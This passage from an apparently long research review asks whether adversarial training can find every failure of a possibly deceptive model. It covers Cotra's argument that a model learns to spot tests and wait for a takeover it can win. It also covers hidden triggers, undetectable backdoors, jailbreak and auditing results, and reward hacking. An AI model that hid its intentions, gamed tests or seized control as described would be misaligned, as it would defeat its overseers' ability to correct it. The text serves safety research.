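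The first factor also makes Christiano's ban on unfair descriptions largely unnecessary. An adversary may now propose "a set of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", but if the model is trustworthy, Amp(M) should assign such inputs an extremely low probability of occurring, so the penalty will be close to zero.

The product cannot exceed the total chance of failure, because it counts only the failures that fit one description. If a model has ten independent triggers, each with a 1% chance of appearing, the total risk is nearly 10%, but a description of one trigger gives a penalty of at most 1%. The adversary would raise the penalty by using a description that covers all ten.

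### Overseeing a model with its own help

Because Amp(M) consists of M plus some help, M takes part in its own oversight. If M is already misaligned, Amp(M) might hide the misalignment. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. He thought people would probably have to be part of Amp(M), at least at first, to make it more capable and trustworthy than M alone.

The scheme also only has to work for the models that training passes through, not for every possible model, so trainers could build the overseer from an older version that they trust. Suppose that a model needs at least 1,000 training steps to become able to deceive this overseer. Shortly before that point, the overseer examines the version from halfway through the period. If that version is acceptable, any problem must have started later, and if not, the problem started earlier. By repeatedly halving the period, the overseer can find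 where the problem began in about ten checks, as long as unacceptable behaviour persists once it has appeared. The trainers then return to just before that point and train differently from there. The weakness of this plan is that somebody has to know how many steps are safe, and if the estimate is too high, the overseer may miss the problem.

Even a trustworthy Amp(M) has to be able to recognise a bad model and correct it, which Hubinger called the oversight problem. He divided it into four conditions. In these, ε is the highest chance of unacceptable behaviour in use that the trainers will tolerate:

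- If the estimator puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour below ε, the true chance is below ε.
- If a model's true chance of unacceptable behaviour is above ε, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the estimator of this.
- The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that the estimator is confident is below ε.

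To estimate accurately, Amp(M) needs a fair idea of what M will encounter in deployment, and the same knowledge might help a deceptive M choose when to misbehave. Amp(M) also has to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger thought this might be feasible because a condition that M cannot detect should not affect what M does. Amp(M) therefore needs to understand only the conditions that M can recognise, and it should know about these because it can draw on M's knowledge.

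The estimator's caution helps with the next two conditions. Hubinger wanted it to assume that a model may be dangerous until it has good evidence otherwise. The adversary then only has to propose a reasonably plausible failure that the visible parts of the model do not rule out, rather than prove that a bad model will misbehave. A bad model would have to deceive the estimator into confidently judging the model safe.

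But a cautious estimator will also reject a good model if it can't verify that the model is good, so Hubinger thought the last condition was the most critical. Training has to find a model that behaves acceptably, performs well and is transparent enough for Amp(M) to be confident in it.

### Why the scheme depends on transparency

Hubinger therefore concluded that transparency was the core problem. Amp(M) needs more information about M's internal workings than M itself has. If researchers could provide that information without making a good model much harder to find or worse at its job, he expected the rest of the proposal to work, with a few caveats. Otherwise, he thought the proposal had little chance.

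He considered three ways to make a model more transparent. Researchers could inspect a finished model, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or design its structure so that different parts do different jobs. In one scheme that combined all three, the model would keep its knowledge of the world, its planning method and its objective in separate parts. Amp(M) could then check that the objective was the intended one, and would only have to confirm that the other parts did not favour one set of values over another. A commenter doubted that this plan was practical, because many kinds of intelligence probably do not divide so neatly.

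Christiano hoped that inspection would reveal malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities for the wrong goal. Training develops those abilities only in parts of the model that do something during training, so a malign failure has to use parts that are already active. Christiano argued that the model must, in some sense, be checking during training whether the conditions for misbehaving hold. The model in his example would have to check some of its training texts for the factors of RSA-2048, and an inspector might detect that check.

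However, a model could carry out that check in a roundabout way that is very hard to recognise. No efficient general method exists for telling whether two circuits compute the same thing, so an inspector might see the computation and not understand its purpose. An inspector could also misjudge a harmless model, which may need to predict what a hostile opponent would do, by mistaking that prediction for the model's own plan.

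Another commenter worried that training the model on the judge's verdicts might produce a model that only appears acceptable to the judge, which would make its faults harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped to use the judge to enforce some simple property that rules out deception, such as caring only about immediate results. His plan depended on doing this before the model became deceptive. The model might still learn to satisfy the judge by accident, but it would not be trying to fool the judge, and Hubinger thought this easier problem was solvable.

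### Failures that the model has not foreseen

Coming up with a solution is usually harder than checking one, and relaxed adversarial training seems to give the adversary the harder job. The adversary has to think of a situation in which the model would misbehave, while the model only has to recognise that situation when it arises. A commenter who raised this difficulty also offered a partial answer. If a model is set to misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, that trigger is already encoded in the model, so the adversary can look for it there instead of inventing it. Good enough transparency should make this possible.

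That answer does not help if the model has no trigger yet. Hubinger described a model that is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The model does not yet represent what would make it deceptive, so an inspector cannot find that information inside it. The adversary can still propose a description such as "a situation in which the model has spent a month thinking about its own position", but Amp(M) would have to predict where that month of thought would lead, and inspecting the current model may not reveal that. Hubinger accepted that the overseer would have to rule out both present and future failures of this kind. He thought the future ones would be especially hard to avoid if other AI systems were looking for situations that would turn the model against its users.

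The judge faces a similar problem, because judging every future situation in advance would require people to assess events in a world they may not understand. A commenter suggested that the standard of acceptable behaviour could instead require the model to respond properly to people's feedback while it is in use. People could then postpone many judgements, but the trainers would still need confidence that the model would keep accepting correction in situations nobody had foreseen.

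### Estimates about a future that training changes

The penalty depends on which situations the model is likely to meet in use, and those depend partly on how training turns out. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis became available in 2026 only after a developer had built a model that could help find it. A commenter feared that the estimates might never settle. When the adversary proposes a dangerous situation, training may make it less likely, and the adversary then stops proposing it. Once training no longer counteracts the situation, it may become likely again.

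The simplest solution is to ask what would happen if training stopped immediately and the current model were deployed. This makes the estimate independent of later training, though Amp(M) has to reason about a future that will probably not happen. According to the commenter, Hubinger had come to prefer checking directly whether the model has some safe property, without using pseudo-inputs. This avoids the circularity but relies even more on transparency.

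The formula also doesn't determine how the work is divided between the adversary and the estimator. If the adversary proposes "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", the second factor is 1, and the estimator has to work out how likely such inputs are. If the adversary proposes "any input at all", the first factor is 1, and the estimator is left with the original question. Both descriptions give the largest possible product, but neither narrows the search. Hubinger acknowledged that his version had moved much of the difficulty from the adversary to the estimator.

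He still saw two uses for a separate adversary. It can present a possible failure in a form that is easier to check, and trainers can reward it for finding descriptions on which the estimator predicts misbehaviour. He also suggested limiting the adversary to proving theorems of the form "if this condition holds, there is an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", and rewarding it for choosing likely conditions. The adversary would then need less knowledge of the world and might have less opportunity to become deceptive itself.

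A specific description can also divide the problem into easier parts. Whether somebody will factor RSA-2048 in the next ten years is a forecasting question, and people can reach a reasonable view on it without a proof or any knowledge of the model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. An adversary that had to demonstrate that a proof existed could not have done so until November 2026, but an estimator could have assigned a high probability to the existence of a proof much earlier. Only the separate question of what the model would do on seeing the proof requires looking inside the model.

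The estimates would still be hard to check. If the trainers will tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance of unacceptable behaviour, they need to know that the estimator is reliable at probabilities that low. Forecasters normally show they are reliable by comparing many predictions with what happened, but the trainers cannot do that for inputs that nobody has yet produced.

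## The case that any finite search teaches a model to wait

Karnofsky borrowed his imaginary company, Magma, from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had used it to reach a gloomier conclusion in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). In her scenario, Magma trains one powerful model, Alex, to do scientific research. Magma rewards Alex for doing well on many kinds of task, mostly as judged by people. It also takes the usual precautions, including adversarial training. Eventually no test that Magma can devise shows Alex behaving badly.

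Cotra argued that Alex would probably still try to take over once it could succeed. She made three simplifying assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce models that could overpower humanity, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, she thought a takeover was more likely than not, though she was not confident of that.

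### Tests change what earns the most reward

Training pushes Alex towards whatever earns the most reward in the episodes it encounters. A penalty in a staged test makes one kind of act less rewarding. Cotra argued that Alex would respond by estimating how likely each opportunity to break a rule is to be a test, and would keep breaking rules when it judged a test unlikely.

She compared such tests to police sting operations in the *Appendices* to her argument, and granted that the uncertainty Karnofsky relied on would deter some thefts and frauds. But Alex would also learn things that no person knows, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did about Go. If Alex finds a security flaw that it can recognise only because of its own discoveries about computer hardware, it can be fairly sure the flaw is not a trap, because Magma's engineers could hardly have planted a flaw they do not understand.

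Alex is a worse problem for its trainers than a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, because that model depends on somebody else to publish them, while Alex's own research keeps producing opportunities to misbehave that its trainers could not have faked. Cotra thought that to solve this, people would have to either keep up with everything Alex learns or find a way to read its intentions directly.

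### Why penalties favour patience

Alex might also misjudge its chances and get caught in a real attempt to seize power. Magma would then impose a large penalty, search Alex's past actions for similar ones, penalise those too, and build new tests around them. Cotra expected this to dramatically reduce the misbehaviour that Magma can detect. But if Magma revises rewards after the event, only the reward left after all the revisions matters to Alex, so its best strategy is to avoid anything that people might discover and punish later.

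That rule doesn't cover a fast enough takeover. If Alex can stop Magma from changing its rewards before anyone understands what it is planning, it won't be penalized. The training data can't include a successful takeover that was penalized, because trainers can only impose a penalty while they are still in control. Each correction therefore discourages hasty attempts but doesn't discourage waiting until a takeover would succeed.

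The argument can be set out in six premises:

1. Training moves a model towards the behaviour that earns the most reward in training.
2. A capable model understands how people train and judge it well enough to estimate when they would catch it.
3. Judges make mistakes that the model can exploit, and even if they made none, honesty would only tie with manipulation.
4. Trainers can penalise only what they detect while they still control the training.
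5. The model will at some point meet an opportunity that it can tell is real, in which misbehaving would end that control.
6. Taking the opportunity serves whatever the model has come to want better than leaving people in charge.

The fourth premise is true almost by definition. The others are empirical, but nobody can yet test the last two directly on a model able to take over. Cotra thought the second was nearly certain for a model that can do AI research, because such a model would know as much about training as the engineers who trained it.

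The claim that every finite search must fail is stronger than hers. She listed measures that might work better than Magma's, including a more targeted search in which other models help to stage convincing opportunities for a takeover. She also thought relaxed adversarial training might help but was at an early stage. To rule out all such methods, a sceptic has to show that the fifth premise still holds under each of them.

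### How both sides can cite the same passed tests

Suppose that weak models misbehave, trainers correct them, and similar misbehaviour does not return. As models improve, tests find less misbehaviour and eventually none. Cotra pointed out that optimists and pessimists would both expect this pattern, optimists because good behaviour learned on one test carries over to the next, and pessimists because capable models learn to anticipate tests. Both sides could therefore cite the same results for years.

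A fall in a model's failure rate on tests is ambiguous, because the model may be misbehaving less often when it believes an opportunity is real, or it may be mistaking fewer tests for real opportunities. Suppose a model takes 10% of tests for real opportunities and misbehaves in half of those. If it never misbehaves in tests it recognises, it fails 5% of tests. Now suppose training reduces that failure rate to 0.05%. The model may still take 10% of tests for real but misbehave in only 0.5% of the opportunities it believes are real. Or it may still misbehave in half of those opportunities but take only 0.1% of tests for real.

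Passing a test is stronger evidence of alignment when a misaligned AI would have been more likely to fail it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a misaligned AI that cannot tell tests from the real task has about a 0.1% chance of passing 300 tests. If an aligned AI always passes, then passing all 300 multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by about 1,000. An AI that recognises every test would pass whether or not it was aligned, so its passing leaves the odds unchanged.

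Cotra did not think any experiment could settle the matter for both sides, because nobody can safely make civilisation vulnerable to a takeover to train a model. But she described evidence that would shift her view. Researchers might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. If they could make many such correct predictions in different areas, they would show that they understand where training fails to find the most rewarded behaviour.

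She gave little weight to experiments on the models of 2022, which lacked the situational awareness to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to learn whether the humans approaching their planet will conquer it. The comparison was deliberately extreme, and fits later models less well because researchers have been able to study hidden behaviour in them directly.

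### Knowing that the search is complete

In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Rohin Shah (2019) objected to Christiano's hopes for adversarial training. He found it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find all the ways a system might fail, but thought it much harder to have a strong argument that it had done so. In his view, inspecting the model's internals did not solve this, because nobody could guarantee that the tools would reveal every failure in a form that people understand. He still wanted more research on these methods, since each removes some failures.

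Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 24th then takes about six months, the 25th just over a year and the 30th 34 years. A team that has found 24 failures and then searches for another six months without success can't tell from that result whether one failure remains or a thousand.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan that would not require a complete list. ARC would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. If the estimator worked, it would answer Shah's objection. ARC presents this as a hope that depends on several unfinished pieces of theory.

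The machine-learning researcher Alex Ray argues, on more practical grounds, that adversarial training mainly makes models more capable. It removes errors that the research team could already see or predict, but leaves the ones nobody can see. Ray also suspects that training creates new weaknesses as it removes old ones, because finished models have weak points that untrained ones lack, and training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another. Ray calls this a conjecture and accepts that training might remove more weaknesses than it creates. If so, a wide enough search by a strong enough adversary could make a model as robust as anyone wanted.

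The complaint applies best to tests that people write by hand. An automated adversary can find failures that no researcher thought of. But researchers still decide what the judge is set to detect, so if none of them has thought of a kind of harm, the judge may miss it even after the adversary has found it.

### Whether good motives could form first

Cotra's argument is strongest when the model already understands its training and has no settled aversion to misbehaving, but early training might instil that aversion. Most adults who learned as children not to steal do not spend their lives looking for safe chances to do it. Judges would catch Alex's first clumsy tricks, which might similarly give it an aversion to tricks in general.

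Cotra doubted this. Alex could just as easily acquire some other preference that went with high reward early on, such as curiosity, and an aversion to tricks might not last if deception kept earning reward. She also thought Alex would be nothing like a child, because it learns to predict enormous amounts of text before anyone rewards its actions. That text may include many papers on how people train models, so Alex might start pursuing reward almost at once.

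One critic of the idea of deceptive alignment draws the opposite lesson from training on text. The critic argues that it gives a model the concepts of following instructions and behaving ethically before the model has any long-term goals. Further training then only has to direct the model towards those concepts. It can do this with tests on which a well-meaning model and a self-serving one would act differently, provided the tests come early enough. The critic puts the chance of deceptive alignment by default below 1%, but that estimate excludes models that pursue reward directly, which Cotra's argument covers. A commenter asked how well the model has to understand the intended goal, since a model that adopts something that only looks similar may still end up with a goal of its own to protect.

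Frequent penalties might also keep a model from forming the habit of checking for tests. A commenter on Cotra's argument reasoned that because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model in small steps, a model should manipulate people badly before it can do it well. If staged temptations and surprise checks by better judges make clumsy manipulation earn less reward than not manipulating at all, each step leads away from manipulation, and training never reaches the skilful kind.

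Other commenters found two gaps in this reasoning. First, abilities may improve very steeply, especially in models with memory, which can learn a lot between training steps. Second, a model can become skilful without practising on its judges. Alex could learn psychology and persuasion from harmless work, such as clearing up misunderstandings about science. Whenever it considered deceiving someone, it would correctly conclude that it was not yet good enough, and it would hold off until it was. Overseers would therefore never see a clumsy attempt, though if they could read its reasoning, they might see it consider deception and reject it only as too risky.

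### Simplicity and the pull of reward

A model might learn to be honest rather than manipulative because honesty is easier to learn. A liar has to keep track of two versions of the facts, which people find tiring. Cotra accepted that this difference could be decisive if honesty earned almost as much reward as manipulation. But she expected honesty to earn considerably less, because judges have blind spots, and she noted that people, such as undercover agents, do lie when the stakes are high enough.

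Hubinger thinks that a bias towards simple models favours deceptive ones, because almost any simple long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training. A bias towards fast models would favour honest ones, because they don't have to keep checking whether it is time to misbehave, but he doubts that models trained for speed could compete with others.

Some researchers make a broader argument from experience, pointing out that gradient descent has repeatedly worked better than theory predicted. For example, models with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new examples. Cotra replied that gradient descent is surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward. That gives little reassurance where earning high reward requires something other than good behaviour.

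Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, challenges the assumption that a trained model seeks reward. He calls a model a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose the reward when it could get the reward or complete the task, but not both. A model can earn a lot of reward without having that preference. Cotra's argument does not depend on the assumption that models seek reward, because she thought a model with some other mixture of motives would also do better free of human control. But without that assumption, her argument relies more on her sixth premise, which is harder to support with evidence from training.

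Cotra considered whether moral scruples might restrain such a model, and concluded that only an extreme form of rule-following would leave people fully in control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a less demanding standard in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that a model needs a motive to reject dangerous options, but that this motive need not resemble human morality and has to work only on the dangerous inputs the model actually meets. An effectively exhaustive search would have the same goal. Cotra's concern is that those inputs include the real opportunities that trainers are least able to imitate.

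### Where the evidence could decide

The sceptical case is only as strong as its empirical premises, and these raise five questions:

- Can an adversary reach every situation in which a model would misbehave, if it may also describe situations or alter the model's internal state?
- When trainers correct a failure, do they remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it?
- How well can models tell tests from real opportunities, and can testers make that harder?
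- If judges have rewarded manipulation by mistake, can a later search undo what the model learned?
- How likely is a catastrophe once a long search has stopped finding failures?

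## Can a search reach every failure?

In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so doubling the search time uncovers only one more failure. The table shows how many failures different amounts of search time would uncover, counting a thousand machines running for a year as a thousand years of search.

| Search | Total machine time in seconds | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
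| One machine for a day | 9 × 10⁴ | 16 |
| One machine for a year | 3 × 10⁷ | 24 |
| A thousand machines for a year | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 34 |
| A million machines for a year | 3 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| A billion machines for ten years | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 58 |

Suppose a developer can afford a thousand machines for a year, and the last row stands for everything that happens to the model after release. The developer finds 34 failures before release, and another 24 appear afterward. Christiano thought a gap like this was inevitable because the world is many times more complex than any training procedure.

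The example also suggests that the time or money an attacker needs to find a failure is a rough measure of how far the search has progressed. If trainers fix each failure as they find it, every fix doubles the time needed to find the next one.

Real searches may do better than the example, because one correction might remove a whole family of related failures and because an adversary, unlike most users, looks for failures on purpose. Experiments can measure how much each of these helps.

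### Redwood's injury experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran such an experiment at Christiano's suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. They treated any new physical injury to a character as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They left that model unchanged and trained a second, smaller model, a classifier, to estimate how likely each new sentence was to introduce an injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. A failure was an accepted sentence that introduced an injury.

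The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly drawn from fan fiction. It then used three kinds of adversary in turn:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand and could see how the classifier scored them. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- A language model, GPT-3, paraphrased the contractors' passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This gave 12,514 examples.
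- Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 examples.

People labelled all the examples, and the team retrained the classifier after each round. The team then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure. With the tool, they took an average of 13 minutes against the original classifier and 26 against the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes).

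In Christiano's example, trainers double the search time by fixing a single failure, but Redwood needed nearly 19,000 adversarial examples to do so.

Performance on ordinary passages did not change. The team collected about 100,000 new ones, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both were so reliable mainly because the team had set a very strict threshold, at which the system rejected more than half of the sentences it sampled. Even so, people comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences liked them almost equally well.

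One result counts against Ray's suspicion that adversarial training creates new weaknesses. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses were probably there from the start.

### What Redwood concluded later

Redwood had hoped for a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive, because random sampling still turned up failures and training had not removed the most blatant ones. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence that described a gruesome injury but that the final classifier gave a 0.1% chance of being injurious.

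The team suspected that much of the measured gain was superficial. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of passages produced with the tool and give them higher risk scores, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. It did poorly even on the kind of passage it had been trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages harmless, although most of them contained injuries.

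Redwood did not take this as proof that the method fails. The classifier was small, and the team had retrained it only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. The contractors were also told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, which encouraged borderline cases. The team thought a larger model, more frequent retraining and a reward for blatant failures might all have helped.

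The experiment does show the value of searching for failures deliberately. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, compared with about $8 for a contractor with the tool. In Christiano's example, a thousandfold saving would be enough to find about ten more failures. The tool accounts for only a small part of the saving, since contractors without it took less than twice as long.

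### Failures that look random

Ziegler also told Filan that the two measurements correspond loosely to two strategies a deceptively aligned model could use. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over before misbehaving, which is the kind of failure an adversary tries to provoke. Or it could misbehave at random, but so rarely that it would probably never do so during training.

Suppose a model misbehaves on one in every ten million inputs, and those inputs are scattered at random. A test on 100,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of finding one, but over a billion uses the model will misbehave about 100 times. Choosing the test inputs more cleverly does not help, because every input is equally likely to trigger the misbehavior.

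A model could get a similar effect with a fixed rule. Ziegler and colleagues imagine one that misbehaves whenever a hash of its input begins with 80 zeros in binary. Only about one text in 10²⁴ would qualify, so a service handling a billion texts a day would take trillions of years to receive one. The trigger is therefore too rare to find by brute force, as they say, but it is also too rare to turn up in large-scale use, where they expect it to appear.

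With 40 zeros, the service would receive such a text about once every three years, and a test on a billion texts would have a 0.1% chance of including one. But an adversary that had discovered the rule by inspecting the model could find a suitable text by computing hashes, without running the model, in minutes on a modern graphics chip. Knowledge of the model's internals can therefore replace a great deal of blind search.

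### Superhuman Go programs

Whether a sentence describes an injury is sometimes debatable, and Redwood's classifier was far worse than people at judging this. Neither problem arises in the board game Go, where the rules decide who has won, each turn allows only a limited number of moves, and the best programs are much stronger than any human player.

Researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates large groups of stones that form a ring and responds to the danger too late to save them. People can also learn to exploit this weakness, and a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation.

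In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions of the dangerous kind. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But further training against the improved program raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using only 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence.

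They also found an unrelated weakness: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games. The developer added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but by May another variation on the ring won 56% of games, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions before each move.

The second defence was closer to the full training loop. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary to beat the program and then trained the program to beat that adversary. The program soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had trained on, and it continued to resist the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,000 positions per move. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when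 the program searched less deeply, but only 4% when the program examined about 4,000 positions per move.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced the type of neural network KataGo uses with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to test whether the old design had caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, so the old design was not the cause.

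This weakens the hope that correcting one failure will remove the whole family of related failures. Nearly all the reliable attacks were versions of the ring, and the differences between them look slight to a human. The programs saw many examples but did not learn the general idea, which a novice picks up in a few minutes.

Tseng and colleagues also found a reason to keep searching. Defending against a known, unchanging attack takes little computation, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. To find attacks faster, they suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input.

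### Why catastrophes might be easier to prevent than mistakes

Both experiments mostly concern what Christiano calls benign failures. KataGo was not trying to lose, and Redwood's classifier let injuries through because it failed to recognize them. A more capable model would have made fewer such errors, even with the same goals.

Redwood's team argued that the catastrophes people fear most differ from KataGo's failure because they take skill. A model that breaks into a data centre and feeds false information to its operators has to know what it is doing, and it can avoid causing this kind of catastrophe by not acting. KataGo has to solve a hard problem of judgement to avoid the ring. The team therefore wanted future experiments to use tasks in which only a capable model can fail badly.

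If that is right, the Go results make the task look harder than it is. But they also leave out a difficulty, because KataGo makes its mistakes whether or not anyone is testing it, and the adversary can learn from every game. A model that chooses when to misbehave would give an adversary much less to learn from.

### Language models as the adversary

People can write only so many tests, so researchers now use other language models for much of the search. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), for example, describes training a model to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. These investigator models succeeded more than 80% of the time. Their prompts are in ordinary language, so people can read them and see what worked, but each attempt is a single message.

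Newer tools can simulate whole situations. Petri, a widely used one, involves three models: an auditor, the model under test, and a judge. The auditor receives a description of a behaviour to look for and invents a scenario that might bring it out. It then simulates everything the tested model interacts with, including the user's messages and the results of running commands or opening files. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared.

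An auditor can work through dozens of steps, adapt to what the tested model does and simulate a fictional office or software project, so it covers much more than earlier searches did. But it covers only situations that it comes up with and can make convincing, and its results depend heavily on its instructions.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for three kinds of misbehaviour, using four pairings of auditor and tested model and scores from 1 to 10. One was reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average reward hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored near the minimum.

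Giving the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, by contrast, raised scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When the researchers replaced the records with only the benchmark's one-paragraph summary, most of the increase remained. The tested models had not changed, so a developer who had tried only the first set-up might have concluded that a model rarely cheated, when the auditor had not found a good way to make it cheat.

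Neither resource made a consistent difference to the other two behaviours, which were giving in to a user who insists on a bad change and obeying harmful instructions hidden among harmless ones. In the tests of harmful instructions, a safety filter blocked many requests from one auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a possible cybersecurity risk. Safeguards on the auditor can therefore leave gaps in the search for the most dangerous behaviour.

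Slater and colleagues also tried more serious behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, but dropped them because they appeared so rarely. They ran 20 audits for each combination of conditions. If a behaviour occurs in one audit in a hundred, 20 audits have an 82% chance of missing it.

### Finding behaviour that researchers have hidden

When an auditor finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the behaviours themselves. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

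When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to produce many varied prompts at once, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activations helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool improved results only modestly on models that had learned from examples.

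Different adversaries also found different things. An agent that could chat freely identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from Petri, it found the deference more often, in 41 runs, but the concern for animals less often, in 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's gaps partly to its standard list of scenarios, many of which involve high-stakes sabotage.

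A developer could combine several such tools and repeat each search many times, which should find more than any single run. But repetition helps least with the behaviours that a tool is bad at finding, and the developer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses from each run are right. The researchers in the experiment could compare the guesses with the known answer, which a developer wouldn't have.

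### How long safeguards last against skilled attackers

Developers have put far more effort into preventing one narrow kind of failure, in which models help users with weapons or cyberattacks, than Redwood could put into its classifier. Outside experts try to get past the developers' safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

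The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. One expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

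The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. In Christiano's example, that would equal about five fixed failures, compared with one for Redwood's doubling. But the comparison covers only two systems, in the area developers defend best. The UK AI Security Institute found much more limited progress for other kinds of request and for some developers. It also found that anyone who can download a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training.

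Models do not automatically become harder to break as they become more capable. Using data from a public competition, the institute found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a wider search.

Results from 2026 look similar. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to provide hacking tips. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weakest models, for about $58 and $278 each. Breaking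 the strongest models cost more than a hundred times as much as breaking the weakest.

These figures measure a developer's whole defence, which often includes separate programs that monitor conversations, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. They still show that the search has not been exhaustive in practice, even for behaviour that developers can describe clearly and badly want to prevent. A skilled person can find a failure that the developer missed within a working day. Most attackers are less skilled than the institute's experts, though, and seven hours of work is a real obstacle for some of them.

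### Backdoors that nobody can find by testing

The failures described so far were hard to find, but a larger search might have found them. Other failures are beyond any feasible search, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their proof, a dishonest trainer deliberately plants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

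The trainer starts with an ordinary classifier and adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the details of the input. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can run both versions but lacks the trainer's secret key has no feasible way, even with AI, to find a single input on which they differ.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the model's weights might notice the machinery for checking signatures.

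A second result shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data, but only in two simple kinds of model whose first layer is random instead of learned. The trainer hides the backdoor in the supposedly random numbers, and no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones. This requires stronger assumptions. For one kind of model, certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, must be hard to solve. For the other, a faint pattern in random data must be hard to detect. Nobody has proved the same for the large language models in use today.

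The theorems therefore rule out a general method that certifies any model as free of backdoors by testing it. A developer could still control its own training process, or disarm a backdoor without finding it. For example, rewording every input before it reaches the model could destroy a hidden signature.

### Whether the mathematics of 2026 changes this

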